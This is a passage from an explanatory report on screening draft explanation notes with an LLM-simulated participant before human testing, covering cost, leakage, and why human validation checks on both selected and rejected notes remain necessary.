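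Screening drafts with a simulated participant could save a lot of money. Suppose the bank has 20 drafts of its note and needs 125 people to test each one, at £4 a person. Testing all 20 would cost £10,000, plus £500 for a group with no note. If the bank first used a simulated participant to cut the list to five, the total would fall from £10,500 to £3,000.

Computation can cost more than ConSim's $7. The replication used 590 chip-hours on H100s, which are powerful chips for running AI models. At an invented price of £2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost £1,475, about as much as 370 participants. The replication made many more comparisons than 370 people could, but a bank with only two drafts to compare might do better to spend the money on people.

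Screening relies on the assumption that if a simulated participant, which doesn't tire or forget, can't learn anything from a note, hurried applicants can't either. This is plausible when the simulated participant has room to improve. If it already predicts 95% of decisions without a note, screening will reject a note that could have helped people. Leakage causes the opposite error, letting a useless note through.

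*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including many cases that the model gets wrong, choosing tasks that a language model can't solve from general knowledge, reporting results separately for several simulators, and adding an empty explanation that only names the category. If that explanation scores highest, the test is rewarding leakage. These precautions make the automated test more trustworthy, but they can't show that it predicts human performance.

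To check the simulated participant's choices, the bank has to test some of the same notes on people, including some that the simulated participant rejected. If it tested only the five selected notes, it would not find out whether a rejected note was better. Adding three of the 15 rejected notes, chosen at random, would cost another £1,500.

Three poor results are too few to rule out confidently that the screen discarded many good notes. If eight of the 15 rejected notes were good, the chance of picking three bad ones would still be about 8%. Researchers would need to pool such checks over many studies, using the same audience, questions and time limit each time. They would also need to repeat the checks whenever they switched to a new language model, since Karvonen and colleagues' stronger simulators gave the opposite result from the weaker ones.

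The checks matter even more if designers write notes to raise their simulator scores. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers can optimise explanations directly for an automated score. That could improve the notes, but it could also produce notes that score well because the language model responds differently from people. A bank that optimises its notes this way should test the final versions on new people, even if the simulator previously predicted human results well.
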